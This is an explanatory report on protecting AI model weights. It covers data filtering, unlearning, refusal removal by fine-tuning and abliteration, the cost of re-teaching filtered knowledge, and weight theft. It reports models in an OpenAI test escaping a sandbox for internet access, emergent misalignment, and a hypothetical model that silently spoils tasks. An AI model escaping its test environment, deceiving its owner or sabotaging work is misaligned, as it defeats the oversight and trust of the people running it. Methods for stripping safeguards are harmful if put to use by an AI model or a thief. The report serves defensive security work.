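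*Deep Ignorance* compared filtering with circuit breaking applied to the unfiltered model. Before any tampering, circuit breaking looked about as good as filtering. It did slightly better when the answer choices were shown and slightly worse when they were hidden, and it had a similarly small effect on general ability.

Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid it, but the same training left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. As with TAR, the knowledge must still have been in the weights, because harmless training could not have taught it. *Deep Ignorance* quotes a 2023 explanation by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities, and that a little further training brings those abilities back.

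Relearning therefore tests whether a method has deleted knowledge or only suppressed it. The baseline is a filtered model, which never saw the subject in training. If an unlearned model recovers the subject much faster than the filtered model learns it, the method only suppressed the knowledge. The team published its filtered models partly so that others could use them as this baseline.

By that standard, unlearning has a poor record. Casper and colleagues write that knowledge is hard to remove or substantially change once a model has learned it. Developers could instead train a new model on an existing model's output, leaving out the dangerous subject. Lee and colleagues tried a version of this in 2025 with encouraging results, but their models had at most 500 million weights and were tested with only 500 steps of fine-tuning.

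### What it costs to teach the subject again

Someone who steals a filtered model and wants the missing knowledge has to remove the refusals, if there are any, and then teach the subject. The cost of each job is

*C* = *h* × *p* + *d*,

where *h* is the number of GPU-hours, *p* the price of one, and *d* the cost of the training data.

Volkov removed refusals from a model of similar size for less than $0.50, reusing existing examples, so *d* was zero. The re-teaching attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two GPUs. At $4 per GPU-hour, those 34 GPU-hours cost $136.

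Data costs far more. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, according to their developers, and the *Deep Ignorance* team thinks that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars. If the data cost $50,000, then

*C* = 34 × $4 + $50,000 = $50,136,

or about 100,000 times the price of removing the refusals. Less than 0.3% of it pays for machines, so cheaper GPUs would make almost no difference.

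The comparison understates the gap in one way, because 34 GPU-hours of training did not restore the knowledge in these experiments. An attacker who trained for ten times as long would pay another $1,224 and might still fail. But the $50,000 figure is a guess, and if someone had already collected suitable documents, the price could fall to a few hundred dollars. The team says nobody yet understands well how the effort spent on such a dataset relates to the damage it does.

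The attacker also has to know which documents matter. The person best able to judge this, a trained biologist with access to a library, would have the least need for the model. Filtering mainly withholds help from people without that training, who could get that help from an unfiltered model once its refusals were removed.

### What filtering leaves in

To test how well the filtered models could use missing knowledge supplied in the prompt, the team had another model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Each question was easy to answer with the abstract and hard for a non-expert without it. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, so combining it with filtering gave better protection than either method alone. No model resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the abstract.

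The team points out that if a search can find the answer, a person could search without the model, so the model adds little. This is fair for questions that a single abstract answers. The argument is weaker for a strong model that can find dozens of papers and combine them into a plan, which a model with 6.9 billion weights and no instruction training could not do.

Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering training data gives durable protection when it removes a whole scientific field, but not when it removes only a narrow topic within one. They also cite OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, where filtering was ineffective. It is hard to say why, because developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how they checked the result.

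Filtering also does little to prevent bad behaviour that takes no special knowledge. Other researchers removed toxic text from pretraining data, and some resulting models were easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. *Deep Ignorance* suggests this may be because precise facts come from a small number of documents, which a developer can find and delete, whereas a model can be abusive without having read any particular documents. If so, filtering can't replace refusals for harassment or fraud.

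The team also tried adding false biology to the training data. They had a model rewrite the 24,453 documents, either with errors a layperson would miss or with drastic changes. This did not clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' biology scores. The team thinks the false documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit cues in the test.

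Larger models may need more thorough filtering, because they learn more from each document and may work out dangerous facts from harmless ones. A developer may discover a filtering mistake only at the end of a long pretraining run, and fixing it could mean starting again.

### Open models with less hacking ability

Hacking is harder to filter out than biology because attackers and defenders need the same skills. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without damaging defensive work. Chinese developers began trying this in the autumn of 2026.

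On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce published a draft that would restrict or ban the export of 40 technologies, according to Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026). The draft would ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, add that models considered "world-leading" could also face restrictions abroad.

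Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro later that month. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed material on cyberattacks and cyberdefence from the pretraining text and reinforcement learning exercises, but kept general programming. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

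The reduced model therefore failed twice as often as the other version (19% against 9.5%) but still completed about 90% as many tasks. It also outperformed Kimi K3, which people could already download, so the release increased the hacking ability available to the public even after the cuts. Moonshot's stated aim was not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That frontier includes closed models, so open models could improve considerably without extending it.

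Nobody has independently verified Moonshot's scores, and with export rules pending the company had a reason to show that its cuts worked. Colville, in *Closing in on Mythos 5*, a newsletter on Chinese AI, puts Moonshot's model only a few points below Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model, on a key cybersecurity benchmark. Finding a flaw in a program mostly requires understanding what the program does, which a model learns from ordinary code. Deleting every text about hacking leaves that understanding in place, whereas the biological facts in *Deep Ignorance* had no second source in the training data.

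Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in early November. Z.AI reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the weights in August. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, the only one of these steps that doesn't depend on how well dangerous knowledge is removed from a model or kept out of it.

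Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety company Fangcun AI, considers removing offensive hacking material from training a good balance of cost and effectiveness, according to Infobae. It probably is, compared with refusals that someone can remove in minutes. Reversing it would take a set of hacking exercises and a lot of computing. Hacking is easier to re-teach than biology in one respect, because a program can check whether an attack worked, so the attacker needs fewer experts to prepare the training.

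### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

According to CrowdStrike researchers cited by Ding and Anderson, DeepSeek's models are especially popular with hackers, who used one against organisations in 14 countries. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek's website had a summary of its policy on severe risks. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026), a Beijing News report, lists four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. Before any release, DeepSeek assesses what the model can do in each area, how likely it is to do it, and whether available safeguards would make the risk acceptable.

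DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers for each area by comparing it with the best open-weight models and the leading closed ones. The table follows the definitions given by Inc. Russia and TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight models | Standard checks |
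| L2 | At least equal to the best open-weight models, but below the leading closed ones | Further analysis and mitigation, approval by an internal ethics committee, possibly release in stages |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Committee approval and documented evidence of a sufficient margin below the company's red lines |

If DeepSeek can't show that margin for an L3 model, it can delay publication, substitute another version or limit some of the model's abilities. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) notes that approval to offer a model through the website doesn't authorise publishing its weights, and that DeepSeek has not announced that it will close any particular model.

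Rating each area separately is sensible, because a model that is mediocre overall can still be good at one dangerous task. The weakness is that the ratings depend on how a model compares with others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best open-weight model scores 60 on a hacking test and the best closed one scores 80. A DeepSeek model that scores 70 is in L2 and needs the committee's approval. If another company then publishes an open model that scores 75, DeepSeek's next model with a score of 70 is in L1 and needs only standard checks, although it is just as capable of harm. Wallace and colleagues warned of this kind of drift when OpenAI published gpt-oss. The red lines for L3 don't depend on comparison in the same way, but they apply only after a model has caught up with the closed frontier.

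DeepSeek also switches off its service's safeguards when it tests models intended for download. This is more realistic than testing the public chatbot, but it leaves the models' learned refusals in place. None of the press accounts mentions a test with the refusals removed, like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

### Removable parts and the full version

Some users, such as vaccine researchers, need the knowledge that a filter removes, so a developer may want both a full model and a reduced one. Producing both by filtering would require two pretraining runs. Researchers have proposed a method, sometimes called gradient routing, that needs only one. During pretraining, documents on the dangerous subject update only a reserved set of weights, and other documents update the rest. The developer then deletes the reserved weights from the public version and keeps the complete model for approved users.

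In a model with 100 billion weights, for example, 3 billion might be reserved, and the public would get the other 97 billion. The method works only if the knowledge stays in the reserved weights. If the labelling misses some documents, other weights may learn the subject from them. The relearning test applies here too. If the reduced model recovers the subject after a few steps of training, it still contained much of it.

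A thief who takes the reduced copy is in much the same position as one who steals a filtered model. A thief who takes the full copy also gets the dangerous knowledge, protected only by whatever refusals the developer trained into it. Any developer that publishes a reduced model and keeps a stronger one faces the same risk. Moonshot could report a score of 90.5% only because it had built a version without the cuts, and a developer needs such a version to measure its filter's effect. The developer can delete that version after the test, unless paying customers use it.

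A developer that never trains an unfiltered version avoids this risk, though it still holds the documents it removed. O'Brien and colleagues did not publish the documents they removed, as a precaution. They also suggest a way to serve trusted users with only a filtered model. Filtered models can still use information supplied to them, so a company could keep the sensitive material in a separate database and connect it only for approved customers. Someone who copied the weights would then have to steal the database too, or assemble one from the scientific literature.

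## What a thief would get from a closed frontier model

Researchers have learned to remove refusals from models that anyone can download, and from closed models that customers can retrain through the maker's service. They can only infer from these models what a thief could do with a stolen copy of a leading closed model, because by December 2026 no company or government had publicly confirmed the theft of a complete set of frontier weights.

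### What is known about thefts

Alper's Reuters article *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* reports that few cases of malicious actors stealing model weights are known. In the autumn of 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their weights, and for details of their defences. He warned that a theft by a hostile group could endanger all of humanity, and that a theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI. His request suggests that even well-placed members of Congress lack this information. Companies may not know that their weights have been stolen, or may have reasons not to disclose it.

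The nearest public case is the one at Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) describes two breaches in October 2026. In the first, someone used the company's internal credentials to get into customers' accounts and, in a limited number of them, reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". The second came through an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' machines. Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026) reports that the intruders reached the company's development machines on 24 October and ran their own job on them. Inc. Russia and Seyfferth's *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen* (2026) both list model weights among the affected data.

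Fireworks mainly gives developers access to open-weight models, so the weights were more likely customers' adapted versions of open models than frontier models. Investigators linked the first breach to a financially motivated group, which shows that ordinary criminals can reach weights. The breaches also show that a developer whose model runs on another firm's machines depends on that firm's security.

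Stealing a model's weights gives a thief more than distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of someone else's. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that American agencies accused six Chinese firms of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on a large scale. A distiller gets only the answers that the service's filters let through, and its model learns some of the original's abilities. Someone with the weights has all of those abilities at once and can query the model without the filters.

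### Which safeguards come with the weights

Developers of closed models rely on classifiers and enforcement of their terms of use as well as training, as Casper and colleagues describe. A thief's copy comes without the classifiers or the enforcement.

| Safeguard | Where it operates | In a stolen copy |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | In the weights | Present, but the thief can remove them |
| Trained character, such as honesty with the user | In the weights | Present, but further training can change it |
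| Gaps in dangerous knowledge | In the weights | Present, and costly to fill if the filtering was thorough |
| Standing instructions from the developer | Added to each conversation | Absent, unless the thief wants them |
| Filters on requests and answers | On the developer's servers | Absent |
| Identity checks, monitoring and bans | In the developer's account system | Absent |
| Later fixes | In new weights or new filters | Absent |

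Missing later fixes does a thief little harm, because most fixes restrict what users can do. But a stolen copy goes out of date. The AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months in hacking, which suggests how long a thief would keep an advantage over people who download a free model. A criminal planning one attack may need that advantage for only a few weeks. A government that stole the weights to catch up in AI research would also learn how the model was built, which stays useful for longer.

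How much work the thief would have to do also depends on which version they take. Judging by open models, removing the released version's refusals would take minutes if the model is small and perhaps a week's work if it is very large. A base model would need instruction training, which takes more data and skill, while a helpful-only version would need no changes.

Frontier developers keep versions of their models with reduced refusals. OpenAI used a helpful-only o3 as a comparison when it tested gpt-oss. According to OpenAI's account of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, quoted in ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, the models responsible, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, ran "with reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes". Developers have good reason to test models this way, since a refusal on a hacking test doesn't show how well the model can hack.

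The same incident is relevant to how well developers can isolate these versions. OpenAI described the test environment as highly isolated, with a single piece of software for fetching code packages from outside. While looking for the answers to their test, the models found an unknown flaw in that software and used it to get full internet access. The incident was not a theft of weights, but a thief also needs a route from a protected environment to the internet, and this environment had one that OpenAI didn't know about.

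A developer can reduce the danger by keeping fewer copies of its helpful-only version, or by deleting it after testing. It would be a mistake to guard that version less closely than the released model just because no customer uses it.

### Retraining closed models through their makers' services

Some developers let customers fine-tune closed models without giving them the weights. The customer uploads examples, the developer trains a private version on them, and the customer uses it through the service. Researchers can therefore test whether refusals are harder to remove from closed models than from open ones.

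In *Illusory Safety* (2025), Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at FAR.AI fine-tuned GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro to remove their safeguards. These were the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then offered for fine-tuning. They did the same to an open-weight DeepSeek R1 model with 70 billion weights. Before fine-tuning, all four models refused almost every harmful request in the StrongREJECT benchmark, and the highest harmfulness score was Gemini's, at 6%. Afterwards, all four scored over 80% and seldom refused.

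No subject seemed better protected than the others. Even the question that models refused most often got an answer in seven of the more than 30 versions of the attack. Jailbreaks leave the weights unchanged, and most of the dozen tested removed far fewer refusals than the retraining did.

High scores did not always mean useful answers. One retrained DeepSeek model scored over 93% and refused only 1.7% of requests, but it no longer reasoned before answering, and its answers were much worse. The team therefore reported a lower-scoring version after checking that it usually gave detailed answers, and a thief would have to make the same check.

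These are interim results from February 2025, and the three closed models date from 2024, so they are old by the field's standards. The closed models were also not their makers' best, because the companies didn't offer every model for fine-tuning. More recent evidence comes from models published by companies that also make closed ones. OpenAI reduced refusals in its open-weight model gpt-oss to nearly zero in 2025. In 2026, Alice removed the safety training from several developers' open models and did not find that stronger safety training helped prevent this. A company might train its closed models to refuse in some more durable way, but it would then have reason to use the same method on the models it publishes.

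A company that offers fine-tuning of a closed model can add safeguards that a stolen copy would lack. It can filter the model's answers, and Murphy and colleagues point out that a simple filter would have stopped their attacks on the closed models in the FAR.AI tests. It can also inspect the training examples, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, though the team got past both companies' checks. A thief faces neither safeguard, and can use methods that no service offers, such as abliteration.

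### Whether a model's values outlast its refusals

Besides training models to refuse harmful requests, developers train them to be honest, attend to the user's welfare and dislike causing harm. If these traits survived the removal of refusals, the model might help a criminal reluctantly or do the work badly on purpose.

Nobody has shown that a model stripped of its safety training systematically sabotages harmful work. The stripped models that Alice tested complied with 96% to 100% of dangerous requests, and some stripped models praise users who say they plan to build a bomb. Researchers have found that a model can still represent a request as harmful after it stops refusing, but this doesn't by itself make its answer worse. The team that found the refusal direction reported almost no loss of general skill after suppressing it.

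Narrow training can also make a model behave harmfully in many other areas, an effect that Jan Betley and colleagues named emergent misalignment in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming exercises in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. On a set of eight open questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave malicious or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice, while the original model did not.

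When users in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model learned to write it but did not give hostile answers on other subjects. The first model's examples seem to have taught it something about what kind of assistant it was, which affected its answers on every subject.

Betley's team compared the model trained on insecure code with a copy of GPT-4o fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, which is close to what a thief would do. That copy complied far more often but rarely showed the wider hostility, while the model trained on insecure code still refused most harmful requests. Refusals and character can therefore change separately, and a thief who only removes refusals will probably get an obedient assistant.

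The risk to a thief is greater if they go on to train the model for a crime. Training on malware that deceives its victims, for instance, resembles the insecure code more than it resembles simple compliance. The resulting model might deceive its owner too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it silently spoils one step in 50. A task with 100 steps would then have a

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

chance of containing at least one spoiled step. Someone using the model for a few questions would hardly notice, but someone who let it run a long operation unattended would have a serious problem.

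Emergent misalignment in a stolen model gives the public little protection, because the thief can test the model and train it again. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to largely reverse it. A criminal project that goes wrong can also hurt bystanders, and a model with hostile tendencies is more dangerous in the hands of someone who has removed every check on it.

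### Copying and running a trillion-weight model

Frontier developers seldom publish the size of their closed models, so consider a hypothetical one with a trillion weights. If *N* is the number of weights and *b* the number of bytes used to store each, the file size is

*S* = *N* × *b*.

At one byte per weight, the file is one terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Storing the weights more precisely, at two bytes each, would double the size. Compression can reduce it. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights, for example, are compressed to about 1.56 terabytes, or 0.56 bytes each.

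A thief who copies the file over a network connection of *r* bits per second needs

*t* = 8*S* / *r*

seconds, because a byte has eight bits.

| Speed of the connection | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

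A developer can therefore gain time by limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced such limits. A legitimate chat service sends out mostly text, which is tiny next to the weights, so a steady large outflow should stand out. Compression would cut the times in the table by at least half, and a thief could spread the copying over many routes. Someone who can plug a drive into the right machine avoids the network limit.

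To run the model, the thief needs enough GPU memory to hold it. Eight GPUs with 141 gigabytes each, the kind Guo and colleagues used, can hold a one-terabyte model and leave 128 gigabytes for conversations in progress. At $4 per GPU-hour, the eight cost $32 an hour, $768 a day and about $280,000 a year.

Removing the refusals costs little beside that. Volkov paid less than $2.50 for a model with 70 billion weights. If the cost grew in proportion to size, a trillion weights would cost about $36, roughly an hour's running cost. A pessimistic estimate, with 16 GPUs for a week to allow for the extra memory that training needs and for failed attempts, is

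16 × 168 × $4 = $10,752,

or two weeks' running cost. Even then, removal would add less than 4% to the cost of running the model for a year.

The running cost is an obstacle for a hobbyist but not for an organised group, which can rent machines only when it needs them. Twenty hours a week would cost $640. The rental company would have a record of the rental and could notice an unfamiliar, unusually large model, but rental companies don't routinely inspect their customers' work.

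Some criminals don't pay for computing. Greig cites investigators at Google and its security firm Mandiant, who found that criminals had hijacked organisations' accounts with AI services and run up charges of more than $100,000 in a day. The same sum would run the eight GPUs for about 130 days. The hijacked accounts gave access to models hosted by their makers, and the criminals would need other credentials to rent GPUs. Their success suggests that many criminals don't need stolen weights, though a hijacked account is still subject to the provider's filters.

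### Missing software and protected chips

Model weights are useless without software that performs the right calculations with them. Anyone can download this software for open-weight models, because their developers publish it or work with programmers who do. A closed developer's software is private and may work only on the chips the company uses. The weights file would help a thief reconstruct the software, because the names and dimensions of the file's tables reveal much of the model's design, and most large language models have similar structures. An experienced engineer could probably work out the rest, though an unusual design might take weeks or months. If the model uses tools such as a web browser, the thief would also have to rebuild those connections. An insider could copy the software along with the weights.

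Encryption can offer stronger protection. The developer encrypts the stored weights, and special hardware releases the key only to a machine that can prove it is running approved software. The machine decrypts the weights inside a protected area that its administrators cannot read. Someone who copies the stored file cannot use it. But the processor needs the decrypted weights to run the model, so an attacker who gets their own code into the protected area may be able to read them.

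*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes two incidents from November 2026 involving companies that use such hardware. The companies use it to keep customers' requests private, not to stop theft of weights, but the protection works the same way. At one of them, Phala, intruders got into a server running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. They also had to break in through a monitoring dashboard outside the protected area.

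At the other company, NEAR AI, the protection was on, but the software inside it had two flaws. A control function for replacing the model's weights could also run code sent to it, and nobody had set a password for it. The second flaw let outside requests reach that function. Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker used both flaws to run malicious code inside the protected machine. Volunteer reviewers had pointed out the missing password as early as August, but they didn't see how an outsider could exploit it.

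Miller attributes such gaps partly to a lack of professional checks. He knows of only one professional audit of the software these services run on, done in 2025, and no company in his survey pays outsiders to report flaws in that software. Frontier developers have much larger security teams and may configure their machines better. The hardware was not the weak point in either case, so encryption should make theft considerably harder if the developer uses it everywhere the weights go, including in research and testing.

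The remaining obstacles are therefore serious for an individual, who would struggle to get the weights, pay for machines and rebuild the software. They are modest for a government, whose intelligence service has engineers, data centres and time. Criminal groups fall somewhere between the two, and could sell a working copy to people who could not have stolen one themselves.

### How developers plan for theft

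The most detailed public study of weight theft is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which the research organisation RAND published in 2024. It describes 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribing employees, and defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 should stop professionals who go after easy targets, and level 3 should stop organised crime and insiders. Level 4 should withstand the routine operations of the most capable states, and level 5 should withstand their top-priority operations. RAND judged that no company could reach level 5 without years of work and help from governments.

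RAND's measures are all meant to keep the weights from being stolen or leaked. They include storing weights in fewer places, giving fewer people access, and encrypting weights even while the model runs. Safety training is not among them because it does not stop anyone from copying the weights.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rules for models with dangerous abilities, says that if weights get out, people may be able to remove any safeguards the company trained into the model or deployed with it. The February 2025 version uses RAND's security scale and recommends roughly level 2 for models that pass its first thresholds for helping with cyberattacks or weapons, and levels 3 and 4 for models that could speed up or automate AI research.

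Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI accepts good refusals as a substitute for protecting a model's weights. The rules Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 have one standard for misuse by customers and another for theft of the weights. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lists security controls separately from safeguards against misuse, and requires both for a model that reaches its High level. Developers revise these documents often, so these details may be out of date.

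Anthropic's 2025 security standard aimed to protect against most attackers, but excluded the most sophisticated state operations and insiders. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public lists both kinds of threat, including state-sponsored hackers, people who might get a job at the company under a false identity, and employees who might be pressured to share sensitive data. Companies list every conceivable risk in such filings, so this is no evidence that a theft has happened. But these attackers have the best chance of overcoming the practical obstacles, since an insider may know where the helpful-only version is and how to run it.

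Developers also need to test a model without its safeguards when they choose a level of security, because the frameworks tie protection to what a model can do, and a model that refuses dangerous questions will seem less capable than it is. Murphy and colleagues recommend testing a model's "evil twin", an equally capable version without safeguards, and assuming in any risk assessment that the model will help with every request as well as it can. They proposed this for models that customers can fine-tune, but it applies at least as well to weights that someone might steal. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss came close to this, and a developer with a helpful-only version can run similar tests before deciding how heavily to guard the model.
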